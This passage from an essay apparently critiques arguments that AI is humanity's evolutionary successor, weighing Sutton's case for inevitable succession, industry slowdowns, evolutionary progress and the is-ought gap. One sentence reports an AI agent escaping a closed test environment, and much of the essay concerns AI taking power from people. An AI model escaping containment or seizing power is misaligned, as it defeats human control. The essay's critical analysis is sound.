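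Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the better strategy. In the mixed populations, 90% of the second generation chose a machine as their teacher, and people in nine of the fifteen populations still used the strategy in the last generation. Many could also explain it in writing. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes an earlier experiment by the same group, in which people copied an AI's better solution but later learners dropped it.

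By the last generation of the mixed populations, every player was descended from a machine through a chain of teachers. Yet in six of these populations, the machines' strategy had died out. A cultural lineage can therefore continue after the strategy that made it worth following has disappeared. The experiment also reverses the usual picture of AI as humanity's child, because here the machines were the people's ancestors.

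### What machines teach one another

Moravec expected culture to pass from machine to machine without us. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much AI agents pass on when they leave notes for one another. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules and tested six models on them. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters.

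With every model, the chain of agents learned less than the single agent. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history was lost in the notes, mostly because writers were summarising earlier summaries. When each writer could read the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Players who received the full record themselves did as well as the single agent.

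AI systems can avoid this loss by passing on full records or copying weights. Copying weights is closer to cloning than to teaching. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which each of ten generations starts from the same original model and trains on text that the previous generation wrote, so the generations pass on text but not weights.

A culture of machines that learned only from one another might not last. Brinkmann and colleagues warned in 2023 that repeated training on machine-made text narrows a model's output to a few traits, though they said human contributions may prevent this. How such a culture develops may also depend on the model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents decided whether to give up resources to benefit others. After each of ten generations, the more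 successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and didn't reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5.

Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that selection might not explain these changes, because new AI agents may have tended to alter the advice in one direction, which would be an example of what Sperber calls attraction. *TerraLingua* (2026) found that simulated societies of AI agents could build on earlier agents' work and form institutions under suitable conditions, but otherwise collapsed or stopped accumulating anything.

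### Libraries, parrots and Latin

Inheriting information isn't enough to make something a descendant. A library that remained after its last reader died would preserve a huge amount of human culture, but nobody would call it our descendant. The same is true of a file of AI weights that no computer runs.

A parrot that says "good morning" at midnight has inherited the sound but not the practice of greeting people. Sutton takes a similar view of language models, and told Patel that they mimic people without having a model of the world. Patel replied that such models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems require new proofs. Whatever goes on inside them, language models differ from the parrot in having inherited human practices, such as proving theorems, translating and programming.

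*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) reports a stronger objection, by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans. They regard large models as a cultural technology, like markets or the printing press, that gives people imperfect summaries of what other people have made. A market price also summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know, but it isn't their descendant. The comparison fits a model that only answers questions, though it fits less well for agents that act, leave records and learn from one another, as the agents on the wiki did.

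Latin is a better precedent for inheriting a practice. In Gaul, it gradually became French as children learned it from their elders with small changes. *Technohybridism* (2026) notes that linguists have long described such change as evolutionary. Many of the first Latin speakers in Gaul had ancestors who spoke Gaulish, a Celtic language. So a language can pass to people who are not biologically descended from its earlier speakers and still be the same lineage.

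By this reasoning, the English that a language model produces descends from ours. But an AI's language and many of its skills can descend from human culture without the AI itself descending from humans, just as French descends from Latin while French people descend from other people.

### Values and membership

The word "child" suggests that AI also inherits our values. *Becoming human in the age of AI* (Högberg, 2026) argues that humans and AI are on different evolutionary paths, partly because AI can simulate emotions and morality but doesn't experience them through a body. An AI may have read thousands of accounts of grief without losing anyone. This is a real difference, but people can also inherit values without the experience behind them. For example, someone who has never seen a war can learn from her grandparents to dread one.

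A bigger problem is that an AI's values can change while its knowledge stays the same. Developers can fine-tune a model to behave quite differently without removing its knowledge of English or mathematics. Moravec expected machines in space to keep some human decency, because a good reputation would help them. But he also thought the laws people had built into them would matter less as the machines altered themselves.

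Family membership doesn't depend on cultural inheritance. A couple can adopt a newborn before she has learned anything from them, and an exchange student may learn a family's language, recipes and jokes without becoming their child. Adoption works because the parents decide on it and the law recognises their decision.

Sutton is therefore partly right that kinship with AI is a choice, since people could decide to treat some AIs as members of the human family. But they can't choose where an AI's knowledge came from. And if AIs became our offspring only through such a decision, being our offspring couldn't have been a reason for the decision.

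### Descent without replacement or a right to inherit

Torres wrote that AIs built from scratch would have no evolutionary relation to us except that we made them. This claim is too strong for language models. Much of what they know and do is copied from people, and would be different if our culture had been different. The claim fits AlphaGo Zero much better, and would also fit future AIs that learned almost everything from their own experience.

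Cultural descent doesn't imply replacement. Australian English descends from British English, and both still have millions of speakers, though the Romance languages did replace Latin in everyday speech. Teachers usually live on alongside their pupils and sometimes learn from them, as Go players now learn from AI programs.

Cultural descent also doesn't give AI a right to what we have. The Romans took their alphabet largely from the Etruscans, but that gave them no right to the Etruscan cities they later conquered. Moravec himself imagined humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and a usurper takes power without a right to it. Patel told Sutton that we would worry about handing power to the next generation of humans if we thought they would be Nazis. They would still be our descendants through both genes and culture.

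## Whether evolution makes succession inevitable or an advance

Even if AI descends from human culture, it need not take humanity's place. Richard Sutton thinks that it will, or that humans augmented by AI will. He gave Patel four premises for calling this inevitable:

1. No government or organisation dominates the world, and people don't agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
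3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

These claims concern politics, the future of science, engineering, and what intelligence does for those who have it, not evolutionary biology. None of them involves reproduction or heredity, so the argument gets no support from the theory of natural selection.

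The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that Sutton used the same premises in a speech that September and described AI as the inevitable next step in the "evolution of the universe". Sutton's own abstract for a talk, *The future of AI*, uses the safer word "development" instead. Astronomers also speak of a star's evolution, but they mean only that it changes as it burns its fuel.

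Calling succession inevitable is a strong claim. Sutton told Patel that all four premises seem "clear and sure to happen". But if each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%. Succession might still happen some other way, but it would no longer be certain.

### Whether anyone could slow AI down

Sutton is right that nobody governs the whole world. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about AI systems that automate AI research. The letter says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown, though they didn't ask for a slowdown itself.

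Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing ahead whatever the other does, though both would prefer to slow down together. Such a race can continue even if no company wants to win at any cost.

Yet some companies have slowed down on their own. In September, Anthropic's head called for slower improvement in AI's capabilities (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI has announced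 that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment.

These delays are short, and Anthropic's other commitment is even shorter. The company won't use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable for 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He supposes that AI might go from the start of rapid self-improvement to a dangerous level of ability in six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days each time would then add only 84 days in total.

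Sutton says only that succession will happen eventually, so a delay of any length is compatible with his argument. A proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, challenges it more directly. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. If this worked, AI could become far more capable than it is today without people losing power to it.

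It's unclear whether this would work. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the two don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The agreement that six AI companies signed at the White House in September was also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Martin expects that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*).

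But countries can coordinate without a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries that disagreed about much else phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes. Few companies can train the most capable AI models too, but coordination on AI would be harder because superintelligence has no obvious substitute and a country that cheated might gain a great deal.

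Sutton also wants this premise to be true. In June 2025 he told an audience in Singapore that people must "resist the calls for centralised control" of AI, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He thinks such control would lead to authoritarian rule and stifle cooperation. That may be a good reason to oppose central control, but if people have to resist it, its absence isn't guaranteed.

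Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he doesn't regard the outcome as fixed. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on what people choose to do, so it is a mistake to picture building AI as a roll of cosmic dice with a set chance of disaster. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) goes further, writing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, though he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. So far, the evidence from 2026 supports Amodei's position better than Sutton's or Karpf's. Companies can change their pace, though doing so puts them at some disadvantage, but nobody has shown that they can hold to a limit for decades.

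### Understanding intelligence and going past the human level

Evolution lends some support to the premise that researchers will work out how intelligence works. Brains evolved, so ordinary matter can produce intelligence. It is therefore possible to build, though it doesn't follow that anyone will understand it.

A stronger argument comes from the history of invention. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions, including calculus, that two or more people had made independently. If Newton had died as a child, we would still have calculus from Leibniz. If one laboratory stopped studying intelligence, another would probably make the same discoveries eventually.

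Sutton may not need this premise, since companies already build very capable systems that they don't fully understand. But if no one ever understands such systems, his "age of design" won't arrive, even if AI takes over.

The premise that AI will surpass the human level is the best supported of the four. The size of a baby's head at birth and the energy the brain uses both limit the human brain, and computers have neither limit. Amodei writes that AI is already surpassing people "in domain after domain". In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) argues that no law of physics makes the human form the pinnacle of intelligence, and that because people constantly want better machines, they will build ones that outdo humans at everything that matters.

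Shapiro nevertheless rejects the conclusion that machines will replace us. He argues that people want to survive, so nobody will make money by building a replacement for humanity. But replacement might not require anyone to intend it, since managers who delegate one task at a time to machines may each make money without meaning to replace anyone. Shapiro considers this possibility too, but says only that he isn't convinced.

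### Intelligence and dominance in nature

The most intelligent organisms hold little of the carbon in living things, which suggests that intelligence does not reliably bring resources. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated how much carbon each kind of living thing contains. Plants, which have no brains, hold about 80% of the total, and bacteria hold about 13%. Animals hold less than 0.5%. Arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs, hold about 17 times as much carbon as humans.

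Sutton could fairly reply that he meant power as well as resources. Humans decide where forests stand and where wolves may live, and by the same estimates our livestock outweigh all wild mammals by about 14 to 1. Bacteria make no such decisions, but they don't need our permission to live, and they would survive most things that could kill us.

Human history also doesn't clearly show that brains alone make a species dominant. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time it was thinly spread and had no farms, cities or engines. People became dominant as they accumulated tools and knowledge and learned to work together in large numbers, though their brains were much like those of their ancestors. Neanderthals died out even though their brains were about as large as ours.

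Biologists have found some evidence that cleverness helps animals cope with unfamiliar problems. Daniel Sol and colleagues compared more than 600 attempts to introduce birds to new regions and reported in 2005 that species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves.

However, brains use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for the ability to learn and found in 2003 that the larvae of these flies competed less well when food was short. Natural selection favours intelligence only where its benefits outweigh such disadvantages, and in most ways of life they apparently don't.

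An AI's position is different because companies pay for its computing power and want it to be intelligent. This is an economic rather than evolutionary reason to expect AI to receive resources, and it doesn't settle who controls them.

The definition of intelligence matters here as well. Sutton told Patel that he likes AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". More intelligence in this sense should help an AI gain power if it has goals that power would serve. But computation is only part of that ability, so a highly intelligent AI could still lack the means to gain power, just as a brilliant prisoner may know exactly how to run the prison and still be unable to open the door.

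So Sutton's last premise is plausible for AI systems that pursue their own goals and can act freely in the world, but it isn't true of living things in general. Whether AI systems will have such goals and freedom depends on how people build and restrain them, which leads back to the question of coordination.

### Ladders of progress

Sutton's four premises leave out his grander claim that AI is the next stage in a long advance. The idea of such an advance is older than Darwin's theory. The philosopher Herbert Spencer wrote in 1851 that progress was a necessity, not an accident. In an 1857 essay, two years before *On the Origin of Species*, he argued that everything develops from the uniform to the varied. He found this pattern in the solar system, living things, governments, languages and the arts, and explained it by a single principle, that every cause has more than one effect.

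Several recent writers have drawn similar ladders with AI near the top:

| Writer | Stages | What puts them in order |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Physics and chemistry, DNA, brains, technology, the merger of humans and machines, intelligence spreading through the universe | How information is stored and processed |
| Max Tegmark | Life 1.0, Life 2.0, Life 3.0 | How much of itself life can redesign |
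| Richard Sutton | Stars, planets, life, designed entities | What each stage gives rise to |

The inventor Ray Kurzweil set out his six epochs in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that each epoch uses the achievements of the one before to create the next, so the pace of change keeps rising. His evidence included a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with steadily shrinking gaps between them.

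Anyone who remembers recent events in more detail than distant ones will get a chart that shows history speeding up towards the present. If a list has milestones a billion years ago, 100 million years ago, 10 million years ago, and so on, each gap will be a tenth as long as the last, whatever happened in between. A scholar with the same habit in 1500 would have found that history was speeding up towards 1500. Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from different sources to guard against bias, but the people who made them all lived at about the same time.

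Tegmark's ladder in *Life 3.0* has a clearer rule. In Life 1.0, such as bacteria, evolution shapes both the body and the behaviour. Life 2.0, mainly humans, can also redesign its behaviour by learning, as when someone studies law or French. Life 3.0 could redesign its body as well. The rule is useful for describing what a new kind of life could do, but it doesn't imply that one stage must lead to the next. Tegmark also defines life as a process that "can retain its complexity and replicate", according to sive.rs' *Life 3.0*. By that definition, if Sutton's designed AIs stopped replicating, as he says they might, they would not count as life and so could not be Life 3.0.

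The ladders also differ in where they place humans. Tegmark's gives us a rung almost to ourselves. Sutton's puts us on the same rung as bacteria and grass, so his AIs would succeed life as a whole rather than humanity in particular. Kurzweil's next rung is a merger that includes us. Each ladder depends on which features of the past we choose to count, and a species with different abilities might choose different ones.

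### Spreading away from a minimum

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould spent much of his career arguing against such ladders. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the tape of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit with animal fossils about 508 million years old, and playing it again. He thought that small accidents would make life evolve differently each time, and that nothing like humans would probably appear. This is the argument from contingency, the dependence of later events on earlier ones that could easily have gone otherwise.

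In *Full House* (1996), Gould explained how the maximum complexity of organisms could increase over time even if evolution didn't favor complexity. He compared evolution to a drunkard who leaves a bar and staggers at random between its wall and the gutter. The drunkard can't go through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter, though he has no tendency to move towards it. Life began about as simple as it could be. Lineages couldn't become much simpler and still live, so if they changed at random, some of them would become more complex.

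To see how this works, suppose many lineages start at a complexity of zero. At each step, each lineage is equally likely to go up or down by one, except that a lineage at zero stays there instead of going down. After 100 steps, the average complexity is about 7.5, and about three lineages in a thousand have reached 30 or more. After 10,000 steps, the average is about 79, but the most common value is still zero. In Gould's view, bacteria are the lineages near this minimum, and they remain the most typical form of life.

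The biologist Daniel McShea asked how to tell this kind of trend, which he called passive, from a driven one, in which lineages tend to become more complex. One test is to look at groups that began well above the minimum complexity. If the trend is passive, their descendants should become simpler about as often as they become more complex.

To apply such tests, McShea needed a measure of complexity that didn't simply rank animals by their resemblance to people. Genome size was unsuitable, since an onion has about five times as much DNA as a person. He instead measured how much the bones in a backbone differ from one another. These bones are nearly all alike in a fish, but in a mammal they differ between the neck, the chest and the lower back. In 1993 he compared ancestors with descendants in several groups of mammals and found no general tendency for backbones to become more complex.

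His result concerns backbones, so it doesn't rule out a driven trend in intelligence. But it shows that one can't assume such a trend just because the cleverest animal alive today is cleverer than the cleverest of 500 million years ago.

### Convergence, arms races and bacteria in flasks

Other biologists think Gould made too much of accidents. Simon Conway Morris did some of the research on the Burgess Shale that Gould relied on, but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected cases of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved eyes with a lens and a retina. Crows and apes both solve problems with tools, though their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago. If only a few solutions work, lineages will keep evolving them, and Conway Morris concluded that something like human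 intelligence was almost bound to appear.

His examples are good evidence that intelligence of some kind would evolve again, but much weaker evidence that the kind that builds computers would, since that has evolved only once. Dinosaurs were the dominant large land animals for well over 100 million years, and no fossil suggests that any of them came close to that kind of intelligence.

Richard Dawkins defended the idea of evolutionary progress in a 1997 review of Stephen Jay Gould's *Full House*. He defined progress as a lineage's tendency to become better adapted to its own way of life by accumulating features that work together. An eye, for example, improves over many generations as each improvement builds on earlier ones. Arms races drive this kind of progress, as when faster cheetahs favour faster gazelles, which in turn favour still faster cheetahs. Dawkins thought Gould had attacked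 only a silly version of progress, in which evolution aims at humans.

This is progress in a clear sense, and Gould's drunkard's walk can't explain it, because random steps don't produce a working eye. But it has no common scale, so a mole can become a better digger and a bat a better flier without either becoming better than the other. The same definition could support the claim that AI models had improved at what people select them for, but not that AI was an advance on humanity. Arms races also don't necessarily leave anyone better off, since a faster gazelle is in no less danger if cheetahs have become faster too.

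Some trends in complexity do seem to be driven. Sarah Adamowicz and colleagues reported in 2008 that crustaceans, such as crabs and shrimps, had evolved more specialised sets of limbs over hundreds of millions of years. When they compared ancient groups with related living ones, complexity had risen in 10 or 11 of 12 pairs, depending on the measure, a result that is hard to explain by random spreading.

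Biologists can rerun evolution on a small scale in experiments. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from almost identical cells and gave them all the same sugar solution. Every day since, researchers have moved a sample of each population to a fresh flask, and they freeze some cells every 500 generations. By 50,000 generations, the bacteria's fitness in these flasks was about 70% higher than their ancestor's. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski found in 2013 that the gains had slowed, but that a curve with no upper limit fitted the data better than one that levelled off.

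This result favours Dawkins, since all twelve populations kept improving. But as natural selection made them better at living in their flasks, it also made them worse at living in some other places. Within 2,000 generations, all twelve had lost the ability to live on ribose, a sugar their flasks didn't contain.

The evolution of citrate eating looked more like Gould's contingency. The solution also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, a single population evolved the ability to do so. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski then thawed cells from earlier in that population's history and let them evolve again. They found no citrate eaters among more than eight trillion cells of the original ancestor, but cells from after generation 20,000 sometimes evolved the ability a second time. An earlier mutation had apparently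 made the later one possible.

Yet the accident may not have been so rare. Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues reported in 2016 that when they selected directly for eating citrate, they obtained 46 separate strains that could do it, some within 12 generations. The repeatability of evolution can therefore depend on how strongly selection favors an ability. AI is under very strong selection for intelligence because so many companies want it. That makes very capable AI more predictable than human intelligence was, but it gives no reason to think that such AI will displace us.

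### Trends, laws and goals

Arguments from progress often conflate a trend, a law and a goal. A trend is a fact about what has happened, while a law is a fact about what will happen whenever certain conditions hold. A goal is an outcome that a system acts to bring about, correcting its course when it strays, as a dog does when chasing a ball.

Trends can stop. Dutch people grew taller for more than a century, but those born in 2001 are slightly shorter than those born in 1980. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that many people who claimed to predict the course of history had mistaken trends for laws. He pointed out that the evolution of life on Earth is a single historical process, and a description of it isn't a law, however long the process has gone on.

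Any inference from past transitions in evolution that AI must come next rests on seven or eight cases, all on one planet. These transitions had different causes and came at very irregular intervals. Complex cells appeared perhaps two billion years after the first simple ones. No one could have predicted from the earlier transitions alone that language would appear, or when.

Showing that succession is inevitable would require a law. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed a candidate in *Biology's First Law* (2010), arguing that wherever there is variation and heredity, diversity and complexity tend to increase unless something opposes them. They illustrated the idea with a new picket fence, whose pickets start out alike but become more varied over the years as one rots, another loses its paint and a third gets chipped. If they are right, Spencer had noticed a real tendency. But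 complexity in this sense means only that the parts differ, so more of it need not mean more intelligence. The law also allows selection to oppose the tendency, so it doesn't guarantee that even this kind of complexity will increase.

Natural selection has no goal, so we can't infer from evolution that life has been heading for AI all along. The people who build AI do have goals, and several companies openly aim to build superintelligence. But Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build it than build it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future". People can give up a goal or attach conditions to it, so these goals don't make succession inevitable in the way a law of nature would.

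A trend is enough to support the more modest forecast that AI will probably keep improving for some years. That forecast is reasonable as long as the money, computing power and research that produce the trend continue.

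## Whether an evolutionary description implies that humans should be replaced

Even if AI were certain to take humanity's place, people could still disagree about whether to be glad of it. Writers who call AI the next step in evolution often seem to settle this in passing, with an argument they don't spell out:

1. AI's succession to humanity is the next step in evolution.
2. We should welcome the next step in evolution.
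3. Therefore we should welcome AI's succession to humanity.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. The first premise has problems of its own, but even if it is true in some clear sense, it only describes what will happen. The reason for welcoming that outcome has to come from the second premise, which nothing in biology supports.

The Omicron variant's displacement of Delta was the next step in the coronavirus's evolution, but that was no reason to welcome it. A defender could narrow the second premise to steps that lead to greater intelligence, which would exclude viruses. But the reason for welcoming AI would then be that intelligence is valuable, and biologists have no special authority on that. Richard Sutton gave Patel a different reason. He said he is open to change because the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Patel replied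 that a Russian who was fed up with the tsar in the 1900s would still have needed to know what kind of change was being offered.

### Hume's gap and Moore's fallacy

The is-ought gap is the point that no conclusion about what should happen follows from facts alone. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality would discuss God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly switch to "ought" and "ought not" without explaining the step. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, takes this as a point about logic. The conclusion of a valid argument can't contain anything of substance that wasn't in its premises.

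The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "good" stands for a simple quality that nobody can define in other terms. He called the attempt to define it as something natural, such as pleasure, the naturalistic fallacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore found this fallacy in the work of Herbert Spencer and of Jeremy Bentham, who thought pleasure was the only good.

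Many textbooks treat the two points as one, which Pigden considers a mistake. From "Fritz is a bachelor" we can infer that Fritz has no wife, but only because of what "bachelor" means, not because of the argument's form. "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form, and its conclusion doesn't follow. If we add the definition of a bachelor as a premise, the argument about Fritz becomes logically valid. Hume's point likewise doesn't rule out using a definition of "good" to get from facts to values. Hume himself defined virtue as whatever gives an observer a pleasing feeling of approval.

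This difference matters if a successionist says that "better" simply means "more evolved". The second premise would then be close to true by definition, and Hume's point alone wouldn't refute it, though Moore's would. If two expressions mean the same thing, it makes no sense to ask whether something that fits one also fits the other, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a bachelor is an unmarried man. But we can sensibly ask whether a more evolved being is better, so the two expressions must differ in meaning.

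A question can pass Moore's test as open even when the answer is yes. Chemists once sensibly asked whether water was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and it was, although "water" doesn't mean that. Some philosophers think goodness could turn out to be a natural property in the same way. A successionist could therefore claim that goodness is the property of being more evolved, but would need evidence for this, as the chemists did, and the Omicron variant is evidence against it.

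### Spencer, Huxley and Dewey

Moore's main example in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, was Spencer's theory of how behaviour evolves. Spencer thought that in the latest stages of this evolution people fight less and cooperate more, and that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as this happens. Moore objected that Spencer had argued only that peaceful conduct was more evolved, without showing that it was better.

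Moore also noticed that Spencer supplied a value premise elsewhere, that life is good if it brings more pleasure than pain. Spencer concluded that more evolved conduct, which produces more life, must be better as long as life is worth living. But more life needn't mean more pleasure. A thousand lives with ten units of pleasure each contain 10,000 units, while a million lives with a thousandth of a unit each contain only 1,000. So even someone who states a value openly has to check that evolution promotes it. A successionist who cares about happiness, for example, would have to show that AIs would be happy, not just numerous or clever.

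The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, rejected evolution as a moral guide ten years before Moore did, in an 1893 Oxford lecture called "Evolution and Ethics". He accepted that our moral feelings had evolved, but argued that our immoral feelings had too, so a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He thought the word "fittest" misled people because they hear it as "best". If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. He thought societies improve by resisting the struggle for existence and helping as many people as possible to survive.

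Huxley had no need to retract anything, though Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, remarked that the lecture sounded something like a retraction, coming from "the pioneer and prophet of evolution". A doctor can explain how a cancer spreads without wanting it to spread. Huxley's advice would mislead only if someone turned it into a rule of opposing whatever evolution favours. That rule is as poor a guide as imitating evolution, because natural selection also produced parents' love for their children.

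The philosopher John Dewey answered Huxley in 1898, in a lecture also called *Evolution and Ethics*. He argued that fitness depends on surroundings, which for humans include laws, customs and other people's ideals. A violent man might do well in the wilderness but end up in prison in a city. Dewey thought that in human society, the fittest may therefore also be the best.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks nature always rewards ruthlessness, but whether it holds depends on the society. In Mississippi in 1850, slave owners were very well suited to their surroundings. To say Mississippi should have been different, we need a standard other than success within it. The same is true of a market for AI. If a system thrives there, it is giving buyers what they want, but they may want the wrong things.

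The historian of science Robert Richards made a more careful attempt in 1986 to derive a duty from evolutionary facts. He argued that evolution has made people want to promote the good of their community, that promoting it is what being moral means, and that people therefore ought to do it. The step from the facts to the duty relies on his claim about what "moral" means, which someone could accept whatever the origin of that desire. The argument also offers successionists little help, because the desire evolved in communities of people.

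### Words that carry a value

Few people would defend the second premise if someone wrote it down for them. It often goes unnoticed because ordinary words suggest it.

| Word | What it describes | What it also suggests | A case where the suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | Whoever takes a position next | Someone suited to the position | Caligula as emperor of Rome |
| Heir | Whoever receives what another leaves | A right to receive it | Someone who inherits by forging a will |
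| Offspring | What a living thing produces by reproducing | Something for us to love and be proud of | Mosquito larvae |
| Higher | Further up some scale | More valuable | High blood pressure |
| Fitter | Likely to leave more descendants in a given place | Healthier or more deserving | Rats that survive poison |
| Next | Later in a sequence | Better than what came before | The next stage of a cancer |

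Darwin wrote a reminder in the margin of a book he owned never to use "higher" and "lower", but he later wrote of "the higher animals" in *On the Origin of Species*. Moore recalled that people had treated the survival of Europeans at the expense of Native Americans as a case of the higher outliving the lower. In Moore's words, this meant "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us", which doesn't show who deserved to live.

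Using a loaded word like "successor" isn't a fallacy in itself. Faggella's phrase "worthy successor" is more careful than most, because it implies that not every successor is worthy. A simple check is to replace the word with a neutral one and see whether the argument is still convincing.

### Sutton's stages in neutral words

Sutton describes the great stages of the universe, from dust and stars to designed entities. He told Patel that "we should be proud" of bringing about the latest transition, and that we could celebrate what AIs achieve as the work of our offspring.

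A neutral version of the passage might read as follows. Dust formed stars, and planets formed around them. Life began on at least one planet. One species there now builds machines that solve problems, and these machines may later build others. People may call the machines relatives or not.

The remaining claims are a history and a forecast, and they give no reason to be proud. Sutton could add that people should be proud of causing something new on a cosmic scale. But novelty alone doesn't justify pride, since people aren't proud of being the first living things to leave plastic in the deepest parts of the ocean.

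Other parts of Sutton's case hold up better when restated. He told Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and that understanding how intelligence works would be a great success for science. Anyone who values knowledge can agree. But understanding something doesn't commit us to letting it replace us. Scientists learned a great deal about the smallpox virus, for example, and health workers then eradicated it.

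Sutton also asks people to set aside their human viewpoint and take "the point of view of the universe". The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the same phrase for the moral principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's. Sidgwick's principle, unlike a list of cosmic stages, would require us to count everyone's good, and therefore every harm that succession did to a human being.

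Finally, Sutton warns people against feeling entitled to a good future because they were here first. He's right that arriving first doesn't by itself give anyone a right to stay in charge, but nobody gains a right to take over by arriving later.

### When successionists state their values

Not all successionists commit the naturalistic fallacy. Many could fairly say that they never relied on an evolutionary description to argue that humans should be replaced. Faggella argues from the value of consciousness. The digital utopians in Max Tegmark's book call artificial life a "natural and desirable" next step, openly making a value judgment even if they don't defend it there.

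If people argue that AI should replace humans because it is intelligent or conscious, evolution has no part in their justification. Suppose that equally intelligent and conscious AIs arrived from another star, with no evolutionary connection to us. If consciousness is a reason to let AI replace us, it is just as good a reason to let these AIs do so. Someone who would welcome only AIs made on Earth must have some further reason, perhaps kinship or pride.

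Shapiro, a former successionist, asks by what standard humans are inferior to machines, and why being superior would mean that machines must take over. The second question is harder for successionists, since being a better driver than you doesn't give someone a right to your car. But Shapiro also thinks that Faggella would have to show that humanity is irredeemable and unworthy of preservation. Faggella doesn't need to show that much, because a person can think that human lives are worth a great deal and that the lives of some future AIs would be worth even more.

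### Whether inevitability removes a duty

Most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", which means nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, nobody has a duty to prevent it. This argument respects the is-ought gap because it combines a factual claim with a principle about duties. Moore also accepted this kind of connection. He wrote that the theory of evolution may help us discover what we can attain and how, though he called this a "humble, ancillary" role.

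Losing a duty to prevent something doesn't give us a duty to help it along or a reason to be glad about it. A doctor who can't save a patient has no duty to hasten the patient's death, and can still relieve the pain. Likewise, if AI were certain to replace humanity, people might still affect when this happened, whether it was violent, and what became of everyone alive at the time.

Effective accelerationists, who want to build advanced AI as fast as possible, might say that their efforts affect only when succession happens. They would then have to explain why it should happen sooner, which doesn't follow from the claim that it will happen eventually.

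Sutton also told Patel that most people have little influence over what happens, even over who controls nuclear weapons. But people can often do together what none of them could do alone, as when thousands of health workers ended smallpox in the 1970s. If people together could prevent succession, each of them might have a duty to do their part, even if no one could prevent it alone.

### Whether evolution debunks attachment to humanity

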